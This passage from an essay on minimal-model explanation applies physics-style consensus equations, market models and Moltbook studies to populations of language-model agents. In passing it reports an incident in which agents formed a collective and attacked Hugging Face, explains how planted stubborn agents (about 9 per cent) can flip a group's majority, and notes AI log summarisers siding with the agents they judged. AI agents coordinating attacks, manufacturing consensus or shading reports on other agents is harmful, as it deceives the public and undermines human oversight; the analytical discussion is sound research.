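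The model and the real fluids have three features in common. Particles affect only their neighbours (locality), collisions preserve the number of particles and their total momentum (conservation), and no direction is special (symmetry). Batterman and Rice think that citing these features is not enough. They require answers to three questions:

1. Why are the common features necessary for the behaviour?
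2. Why are all the other details irrelevant?
3. Why do such different systems have these features in common?

Their other example is Ronald Fisher's 1930 explanation of why many species have equal numbers of males and females. If males are scarce, each newborn male has better mating prospects, so parents inclined to have sons get more grandchildren and males become more common. The same applies to females when they are scarce. The argument requires that raising a son takes the same resources as raising a daughter, on average, but it leaves out almost everything else about the species.

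### Renormalisation

Batterman and Rice answer their questions with renormalisation, which means coarse-graining a system repeatedly and checking which features remain. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (Povich, 2018) describes a simple version for a grid of tiny magnets, or "spins", that each point up or down. A physicist divides the grid into blocks of four, replaces each block with one spin that points the way most of the four did (tossing a coin for ties), shrinks the new grid to the old spacing, and repeats the process.

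Suppose that 60 per cent of the spins point up, scattered at random. After one step, about 65 per cent of the blocks point up. Further steps give 72, 80, 90 and 97 per cent, and eventually every block points up. A grid that starts at 52 per cent gets there too, though it takes longer. One that starts at exactly 50 per cent stays there. States that no longer change, such as "all up", are called fixed points, and all the systems that end at the same one form a universality class. (Spins in a real magnet also influence their neighbours, which makes the calculation harder.)

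Water and the lattice gas belong to the same universality class. Batterman and Rice conclude that the flow depends on the features that members of the class share, not on the details that renormalization discards on the way to the fixed point.

### Whether the model itself explains anything

In 2015, the philosopher Marc Lange objected that sharing an outcome does not make a model explanatory. If the lattice gas explains water because both reach the same fixed point, water should explain the lattice gas equally well, but no scientist thinks it does. He also argued that reaching the same fixed point is itself a common feature, so Batterman and Rice rely on the kind of account they reject. Finally, he saw no reason why an explanation had to answer all three questions. The symmetry of a fluid can help explain its flow even if nobody knows why the fluid is symmetrical.

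*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a defence of Batterman and Rice, replies that Lange mistakes what they want to explain. They want to explain why many different fluids flow alike, and the model does not explain the behaviour of any one fluid by itself. Until somebody shows that the details are irrelevant, the resemblance between the lattice gas and water might be a coincidence. The defence accepts that members of a class share features, but denies that pointing to those features provides the explanation.

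Povich thinks the features do explain the behaviour. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly round, and we can explain this without saying why colour is irrelevant or why such different objects are all round. He argues that renormalisation does not answer those further questions anyway, because it shows that details are irrelevant but not why. In his view, renormalisation is a method for finding the features on which the behaviour depends, and a model explains by representing those features correctly. Povich keeps the mechanists' idea that an explanation must get something right about the world, but drops their requirement that it be a cause.

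His account also explains where a model fails. Many liquid crystals consist of rod-shaped particles that line up in one direction, so they lack the fluids' symmetry. The ordinary Navier–Stokes equations therefore do not describe them.

Povich seems right that finding the relevant features is usually enough, but the defence is right that a matching outcome proves little by itself. EconAgent, for example, is a simulated economy in which language models play households that decide how much to work and spend. Researchers often cite it for reproducing Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, found that the law appears in EconAgent whatever policy the households follow, because the simulation's accounting produces it. The match is therefore not evidence of whether the agents behave like people.

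### One equation for agreement

The simplest model of a magnet also works as a model of a group choosing between two options, A and B. Let *m* be the share of agents that favour A minus the share that favour B, so that *m* is 1 if everyone favours A and 0 if the group is evenly split. Each agent sees the whole group's opinions and chooses A with probability

P(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At β = 0 they toss a coin, and at very high values they always join the larger side. Physicists call this a mean-field model because each agent responds to the average of the whole group. The group is in balance when the agents' choices reproduce the *m* they responded to:

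*m* = tanh(β*m*)

Suppose 55 per cent favour A and everyone chooses again repeatedly. If β is 0.8, the share falls to 54 per cent, then 53, and drifts back to an even split. If β is 1.5, it rises to 57 per cent, then 61, 66 and 72, and settles at about 93 per cent (*m* = 0.86). Below the threshold of β = 1, an even split is the only equilibrium, so a small group can agree only by luck and a large one practically never will.

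This small case shows why the exact shape of the S-curve makes no difference to the threshold. For any smooth curve that treats A and B alike and flattens out as the majority grows, a small majority grows only if the curve's slope at the midpoint is greater than 1. Just above the threshold, *m* also increases with the square root of the excess for nearly all such curves. With tanh, *m* is about 0.17 at β = 1.01 and 0.33 at β = 1.04, so four times the excess gives roughly twice the majority. Another curve would change the two values, but *m* would still roughly double.

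A 93 per cent majority falls short of unanimity, which is harder to reach in larger groups. When all the others favour A, an agent chooses B with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), which is 4.7 per cent at β = 1.5. A group of ten will therefore often be unanimous, but in a group of 100 about five agents will choose B each round. A group of *N* agents can be expected to reach unanimity only if β is above roughly ½ ln *N*. At β = 1.5, the limit is about 20 agents.

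### The largest group that can agree

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested whether language models follow this equation. They gave each agent a list of the other agents' random names and current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The opinions were meaningless letters, and agents updated one at a time. Most models slightly preferred one letter, so the software kept swapping the labels.

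Groups of 50 agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo always reached unanimity within ten rounds, while groups running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The tanh curve fitted nine of the ten models tested, each with its own β. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.

For most models, β fell as the group grew, so each had a size beyond which unanimity became unlikely. In one run, 150 Llama 3 agents could not agree. The researchers split them by opinion and let each part try again, until only small, stable groups remained. The size limit was higher for models that scored better on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. De Marzo and colleagues compared the limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships.

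These results are now mainly of historical interest, because AI companies have since replaced all of the models. Itkin repeated the test in 2026 with some newer ones:

| Model | Limit in De Marzo and colleagues | Limit in Itkin |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B (version 3, then 3.3) | about 30 | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | not tested |
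| DeepSeek | not tested | none |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 | not tested | none |

The two columns measure different things. De Marzo and colleagues looked for the size at which unanimity becomes unlikely, while Itkin looked for the size at which β falls below 1 and even a lasting majority disappears. DeepSeek's β stays at about 1.9 however large the group is. According to the equation, about 97 per cent of its agents would then side with the majority in a group of any size, but unanimity would become unlikely above about 45 agents. Itkin warns that his method overestimates β in small groups, and he does not claim that his limits are exact.

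In his most informative experiment, he told GPT-4o how many agents supported each opinion. Its β then stopped falling as the group grew, and the limit disappeared. He concludes that the limit comes from how agents read a long list, not from a law about large groups. But when he asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, it did equally well on lists of every length, and De Marzo and colleagues had also found little difference in simple counting tasks. This suggests that the model could count a long list but did not do so reliably when asked for its own opinion. Under either explanation, the "critical group size" depends on the model and its instructions, since adding one sentence to the prompt removes it, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a constant of AI societies.

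### Traders that bid at random

Economics has its own well-known minimal model. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with programs that made random offers in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both call out prices. Under a budget rule that stopped buyers from bidding more than the goods were worth to them and sellers from asking less than their costs, the programs achieved close to 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade, about as much as people did.

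A small example shows how the rule helps. A seller has one book that cost her 6, and she asks for a random price between 6 and 20. One buyer values the book at 14 and another at 9, and each bids a random amount up to that value. The seller meets them equally often, with new offers each time, and sells at her asking price as soon as a bid reaches it. A sale to the first buyer creates a gain of 8, and a sale to the second creates a gain of 3. The first buyer gets the book 82 per cent of the time because he can bid higher, so the average gain is 7.1, or 89 per cent of the maximum. If everyone instead made random offers between 0 and 20 regardless of cost or value, each buyer would get the book half the time, and the average gain would be 69 per cent of the maximum.

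The result holds less well for prices than for gains. Competition between the two buyers should make the book sell for between 9 and 14, but the random traders' average price is about 8.4. In *Zero Is Not Enough* (1997), Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten found that random traders' average prices approach the competitive level only in special cases, such as when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical, and that traders in other markets need at least a simple way to learn.

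The result also depends on the type of market. The Q-learning programs that Calvano and colleagues studied never sold below cost either, but they learned to keep prices well above the competitive level. Random traders could not do this, because they cannot punish a rival for cutting its price.

### Testing for a common law

A macro law for a population of AI agents is universal if it still holds when an engineer changes the models, the prompts or the network connecting the agents. The form of the law must stay the same, but a few numbers, such as β, can vary.

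There is some evidence of universality among language models. The tanh curve fitted models from three companies, and De Marzo and colleagues found that its shape stayed the same when they changed the model's randomness setting and, for the most advanced models, when they tried five different wordings of the prompt. Itkin found that the curve also fitted a newer model. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) applies the same family of equations to agents that debate, and adds a term for each agent's own preference. *Physics of Agents* (2026) also builds on models of magnets, and uses a measure from models of disordered magnets to distinguish polarisation from consensus.

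Such fits are weaker evidence than they may seem, because many S-shaped curves look alike and adjusting β can hide much of the difference between models. The law also fails in several known cases, including when the labels have meaning. When De Marzo and colleagues used "yes" and "no" as labels, the agents preferred "yes" so strongly that the curve no longer fitted, even when the labels were swapped at random.

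A preference can also produce agreement that looks like herding. If an agent choosing alone would pick A 60 per cent of the time, the equation gains a constant of 0.2 and becomes *m* = tanh(β*m* + 0.2). At β = 0.8, which is too low for a lasting majority without the preference, 79 per cent of the group chooses A. The majority for A also grows smoothly as β rises, with no threshold. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a smooth change of this kind among language-model agents on a grid, and attributes it to the models' preference for particular labels. The preference takes these agents out of the magnet's universality class because A and B are no longer interchangeable, much as liquid crystals fall outside the class of ordinary fluids because their particles are rod-shaped. The agents may also respond to the order in which the prompt lists their neighbours, which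 the magnet model leaves out.

Agents that remember past encounters, like those in the naming game, vary more. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) derives mean-field equations for very large populations of such agents. With most combinations of model and word pair, either one word always wins or both are stable once established. But large Llama populations that had to choose between "old" and "young", or "less" and "more", never reached consensus. An analyst therefore cannot predict the outcome without knowing the model and the words.

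The network matters most. Suppose the agents form a long ring and each reads only its two neighbours. An agent on the border between a stretch of A and a stretch of B sees one of each and chooses at random, so the border wanders. New stretches also keep forming, because even at β = 3 an agent whose neighbours both favour A chooses B about once in 400 times. In a ring of 10,000 agents that nearly all favour A, this happens about 25 times a round. Ernst Ising showed in 1925 that a long chain of magnets never develops lasting order at any temperature above absolute zero, which corresponds to any finite β. The same agents would agree almost unanimously if each could see the whole group.

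Itkin found a similar contrast in models fitted to real agents' decisions. OASIS, a simulated social network, can show everyone the same ranking of posts or give each community its own feed. With the common ranking, the error from treating the population as one average agent shrinks as the population grows, falling to a tenth with 100 times as many agents. With separate feeds, the error stops shrinking unless the number of communities also grows. The mean-field law can still be useful in that case, but the analyst has to write one equation for each community and connect them.

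### Agents that know the law

A language-model agent, or its owner, can read about majority-following and use it, whereas a water molecule cannot use the Navier–Stokes equations. Suppose that a large group with β = 1.5 has settled on A, and somebody adds agents that always support B. Solving the equation with these agents included shows that the majority for A survives until the added agents make up about 9 per cent of the total, beyond which the other agents switch to B. The law still holds in this case, and whoever added the agents depends on it to cause the switch. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, lists swarms of malicious AI agents that create an artificial consensus online among the risks that such research could help to reduce.

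In other cases, a trader who exploits the law breaks it. Suppose the keener of the two book buyers notices that everyone bids at random and decides to always bid 7. He now gets the book 67 per cent of the time instead of 82, but pays less for it, so his average profit rises from 4.4 to 5.0. The market's efficiency falls from 89 per cent to 79. One trader's strategy, an irrelevant detail in the minimal model, now affects the result.

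Robert Lucas raised this problem in economics in 1976, arguing that a regularity in past data may disappear once a government bases policy on it, because people change their behaviour in response. The agents that De Marzo and colleagues tested had nothing to gain from choosing either letter, and the researchers say that groups with incentives or unequal information need further study. If agents do have something to gain, their β depends partly on what they expect the others to do, so an analyst cannot assume that a measured β will stay the same after the agents learn of it.

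## What it takes to understand the whole

Someone who knows the equation *m* = tanh(β*m*) can predict whether a large group of agents will settle on one option, but can't use it to explain why a particular agent chose that option. A complete log would show everything that agent had read, but wouldn't tell us whether a larger group would also have agreed. Whether having the equation or the log counts as understanding the group depends on what understanding is, and philosophers of science have tied it to several different abilities.

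### What people can do when they understand

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward argued that a good explanation lets people work out what would have happened if things had been different. The formula for the two-shop market lets people do this, unlike a log of the market's prices.

Henk de Regt, in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), emphasises a different skill, the ability to see a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. He thinks scientists need theories that are intelligible to them, and that this ability is one sign of intelligibility. A physicist who pictures a gas as flying molecules sees at once that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. A shopkeeper might see that prices will climb if one program adds a large premium and the other applies a small discount. This kind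 of insight is less reliable near a threshold. A 25 per cent premium sounds bigger than a 20 per cent discount, but the two cancel exactly (1.25 × 0.8 = 1).

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to its result, and essentially opaque if the person could never know them. Whether a process is opaque depends heavily on what counts as a step. At a minute each, one person could read the 70,000 messages and files from the OpenAI message board in about 29 working weeks. But a model that uses 100 billion weights for every word performs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications per word, which would take a person over 6,000 years at one a second. Behaviour that analysts can derive only by simulation is often opaque for the same reason, since the computer goes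 through the steps for them. Opacity does not rule out the other abilities, though, since the physicist understands the gas without following a single molecule.

### New concepts and readable layers

People may also lack the right concepts to understand what they are looking at. In *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, Humphreys illustrates conceptual emergence with convolutional networks, which recognise images by passing them through successive layers. Early ones worked well, but nobody understood why, because people could not interpret the numbers in the inner layers. The networks also seemed to show several marks of emergence, since each layer depended on the one before yet represented the image in a new way.

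Researchers then found a method for mapping a layer's numbers back onto pixels. The first layer represented edges, the next represented combinations of edges, and so on up to the final classification. Humphreys compares the method to a medical scan, in which a mathematical operation turns unreadable raw data into a picture of the body. He thinks seeing how each layer builds on the last undermines the original impression of emergence.

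That seems right about the mystery, but a single pixel has no edge, so people still needed the new concept after the mystery had gone. Humphreys also leaves open whether the readable pictures are artefacts of the method that produces them. In a reply to a reader, he adds that people train most image-labelling systems to give answers humans can use, so it may not be surprising that the systems' inner representations match human concepts. He would find it more interesting if a network's layers combined in an orderly way but matched no concept anyone already had. Agents that write HOLD on a message board are an easy case, because they took the word from human text. If agents developed a convention with no human counterpart, investigators might need a new concept before they could notice it.

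### Five abilities

Suppose a hundred companies use buying agents built on the same model. An agent orders spare batteries if its supplier emails a warning of a shortage, or if a shared web page shows at least five orders from the day before. On Monday the supplier emails ten agents, and those ten order. On Tuesday all hundred order, and they keep ordering every day after that. Someone who fully understood this system could do at least five things, but a person can have any one of these abilities without the rest:

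1. **Tell interaction from common cause.** The orders for Monday and Tuesday would have been the same if the supplier had emailed the other ninety agents on Tuesday. An engineer hides the page, sees that only agents with emails still order, and concludes that the orders spread through the page. She may have no idea that the threshold is five.
2. **Answer what-if questions.** From past trials, a supplier knows that four emails lead to four orders and then nothing, while five lead to a hundred orders the next day. He has never heard of the page.
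3. **See roughly what will happen.** An economist knows that buyers who watch one another can turn a small scare into a large one. She has not checked whether these agents do.
4. **Follow the steps.** An auditor can list everything that agent 37 read before it ordered, including the page, a news story and its own notes. He cannot say which of them made it order.
5. **Describe the whole in suitable concepts.** A clerk who sees only daily totals sorts the days into "calm" and "scare". These are useful macro-states, but he does not know what starts a scare.

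The abilities overlap, since telling interaction from common cause means answering a what-if question about what the agents would have done without access to one another. That distinction comes first because people who confuse the two will look for the explanation in the wrong place.

### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents seemed to be claiming consciousness, publishing manifestos against humanity and founding a religion called Crustafarianism. Many commentators took this as the spontaneous behaviour of a new society, but the agents might have acted alike because they ran on similar models and followed the same instructions, or people might have told them what to post. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) notes that outside observers cannot see the prompts that configure the agents, so they cannot check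 these explanations directly.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to detect human involvement from the timing of posts. Moltbook agents run in a program called OpenClaw, which wakes them at set intervals to check the site, initially every four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, whereas people prompt their agents at irregular times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.5. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

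The data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over 14 days. Only 9,838 agents had posted at least five times, the minimum needed for a score. Of these, 15.3 per cent counted as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced. Li looked for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted attention. None came from a clearly regular agent, and the first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all came from irregular ones. The affectionate phrase "my human" appeared in the platform's instructions.

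A security breach that took the site offline on 31 January provided a further test, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand when it returned. In the first six hours after the site came back, 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Anti-human posts fell to about a seventh of their earlier share. Li concludes that people were responsible for most of the viral content.

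That may well be true. Security researchers had found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and journalists reported a flaw that let people post as any agent. But the timing evidence is weaker than it looks, because agents that returned quickly had attentive owners, who were not necessarily telling them what to write. Posts with the phrase "my human" also became almost four times rarer after the shutdown, although Li attributes them to the platform's instructions.

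The shutdown also distorts the measure itself. Li calls it a 44-hour shutdown, but the stated times put it at about 68 hours. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, with 20 ordinary gaps and one of 68 hours, would score nearly 2 and count as human-influenced. Even a 44-hour gap would put it above 1.4. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second, but no correction for this one. (It can't explain everything, since only 9.2 per cent of agents looked autonomous in the busy days around the start of the shutdown.)

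*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons for doubt. On 5 February, in the middle of Li's data, the platform changed the checking interval to 30 minutes. An agent that posted at every check, for five days on each schedule, would score about 1.2. The paper also found that 99 of the 100 most active agents had irregular timing, though it counted comments as well as posts. These agents acted in bursts, with actions often less than a second apart, which suggests scripts rather than people typing prompts.

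Li acknowledges having no set of posts known to be prompted or unprompted against which to check the method. The paper is also inconsistent about whether human-run or autonomous agents came back first. Li wrote it in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

### One instruction file for every agent

Moltbook agents regularly download the same instruction file and follow it step by step, so an edit to that file can change what thousands of them do without any agent influencing another. Outsiders can read the file too. To study this common cause, Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days, found 41 archived versions of the platform's instruction files, and compared activity before and after six changes.

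Some of the effects were large. After the platform limited what new agents could do on 8 February, their average number of first-day actions fell by 88 per cent. Around 1 March, the instructions began telling agents not to post merely because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48 per cent. The files may also explain an apparent convention. One community, called "general", held 63 per cent of all posts, and every posting example in the instructions used it. (Automated cryptocurrency messages made up most of its content.)

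Even so, reading the file is not enough to predict what the whole system will do. After the change on 5 February, the share of posts with any comment fell from 90 to 32 per cent, even though more frequent checks might be expected to bring more replies. The number of posts had grown faster than the number of comments.

The new instructions were available to every agent at once, so these before-and-after comparisons have no control group, and the site was changing in other ways. On 25 February, for instance, the platform introduced puzzles to verify posts and relaxed its advice on following other agents. Posts rose by 160 per cent, but nobody knows how much each change contributed.

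Other researchers asked whether Moltbook agents influence one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tracked the content of agents' posts over time and found "interaction without influence", meaning that agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. The researchers assumed no people were involved, which Li's study gives reason to question. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and reports that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in later replies. Both results could be right if agents change how often or how angrily they write but not what they write about. However, a hostile post and its hostile replies may share a cause, such as a political topic.

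### Running the agents in isolation

The most direct way to distinguish the effects of interaction from those of common causes is to run the same agents separately with the same inputs. Each buying agent could receive its usual emails and its own copy of the page, without the other agents' orders. If it still ordered, those orders could not be the reason. Outsiders cannot do this with Moltbook because they lack the agents' prompts and records, but researchers can do it in the laboratory.

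Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave groups of eight identical agents private briefings about how to divide a budget. Some groups then held 30 rounds of paired conversations and others held none. Before and after, every agent took a ten-question personality test unrelated to budgets. The agents that talked changed their answers by an average of 0.18 points per trait more than those that didn't. The difference was statistically significant in both budget scenarios and remained when the researchers repeated the test with the randomness in the answers switched off.

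But the agents that had no conversations had also written nothing between the tests, so the researchers added groups in which each agent wrote privately about the budget, making as many calls to the model as an agent that talked. Private writing produced about three quarters of the extra change, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Most of the apparent effect of conversation may therefore come from an agent's own writing, which the researchers could not have found by comparing talking agents only with idle ones.

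Zheng and colleagues also warn against counting interacting agents as separate observations, because each has affected the others. The 1.3 million posts on Moltbook come from a single history, and nobody knows how a second one would have gone.

Running a system repeatedly in separate worlds can help explain its collective behavior. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) adapts Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose songs in parallel worlds. The agents could see how popular each option was in 16 worlds, but not in one other. If the same option wins in every world, the agents probably share a preference for it, but if the winners differ, early choices probably mattered. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) also uses repeated worlds, each with 50 agents that have their own personas and choose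 whom to contact. It compares how often a pair's pattern of communication recurs with what chance would produce. A recurring pattern is not an accident, but it may come from the personas if the same ones enter every world.

Researchers can also build the isolated baseline into a statistical model. In *Physics of Agents*, one formula predicts an agent's next opinion from only its persona and the question, and another adds a single number for the pull of the majority. Any improvement in accuracy from the first formula to the second suggests how much the majority matters. High accuracy alone means little, because opinions change so rarely that predicting no change is often correct.

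### A story with a founding moment

Even if investigators establish that agents influenced one another, they still have to make sense of thousands of small exchanges. Grinbaum argues that people can do this only by turning the record into a much shorter story, with a beginning, turning points and a protagonist. Otherwise, he writes, there "may be no intelligible object for human understanding at all".

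Grinbaum compares the OpenAI incident to an ancient Jewish story in the *Book of the Watchers*. Two hundred angels plan to descend to earth and take human wives. Their leader, Shemihazah, fears that the others will back out and leave him to be punished alone, so they all swear an oath on Mount Hermon. The oath turns their separate intentions into a joint undertaking. Rousseau's social contract similarly represents a people as if one agreement had created it, although no such meeting need have taken place. He calls it a "Hermon moment" when people retell a gradual process as if it had begun with a founding act.

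No agent on the OpenAI board proposed forming a collective. The first message on the main board was a request for help. Another, less used board already existed, and the conventions that gave the collective its authority developed later. Presenting that request as the birth of the collective would create a Hermon moment.

Such a story puts events in order, explains how later agents could arrive to find rules already in place, and gives people something to discuss. But it leads readers to assume, wrongly, that the collective would not have formed without the first message. The agents might well have gathered on the other board. The story also needs a leader, although the most visible coordinator did not lead the attack on Hugging Face, and it merges many different reasons into one purpose. Grinbaum adds that blaming a "rogue AI collective" can draw attention away from the people who designed,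 deployed and supervised the agents.

Li's search for the first post on each Moltbook theme carries a similar risk. The earliest post about consciousness may not have caused the later ones, because agents trained on similar text could have raised the subject independently. About 88 per cent of the posts and comments on the theme were new posts, not replies, which fits a common cause at least as well as it fits spread from a single source.

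Grinbaum's claim that people need stories seems too strong. An epidemiologist can understand an outbreak through its rate of spread without knowing who fell ill first, and minimal models let us understand some groups of agents in a similar way. Stories are more useful for questions about a particular history, such as why a group of agents attacked a certain company.

### Summaries of records nobody can read

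Grinbaum notes that the AI systems that helped read the OpenAI logs were sometimes too sympathetic to the agents they were judging. Even a perfectly accurate summary might not provide much understanding. Readers who learn that seven hundred agents joined an attack still can't say what would have stopped it. A rule such as "an agent orders when the page shows five orders" would be more useful, because readers could apply it to cases that the summary didn't mention.

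Investigators also need some reason to believe the summary. Two summaries that agree are weak evidence if the same model wrote both, since it may have made the same mistake twice. A better check is to use the summary to predict something new. If the battery orders are explained in the summary by the shared page, an engineer can hide the page, rerun the agents and see whether the orders still occur, without reading the rest of the record.

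When nobody can rerun the system, people can still check some claims by sampling. Suppose someone summarises 70,000 messages and reports that threats were rare. If an investigator reads 300 of the messages chosen at random and finds no threats, she can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one message in a hundred contains one. But if a single message changed the course of events, the chance that her sample includes it is less than one in 200.
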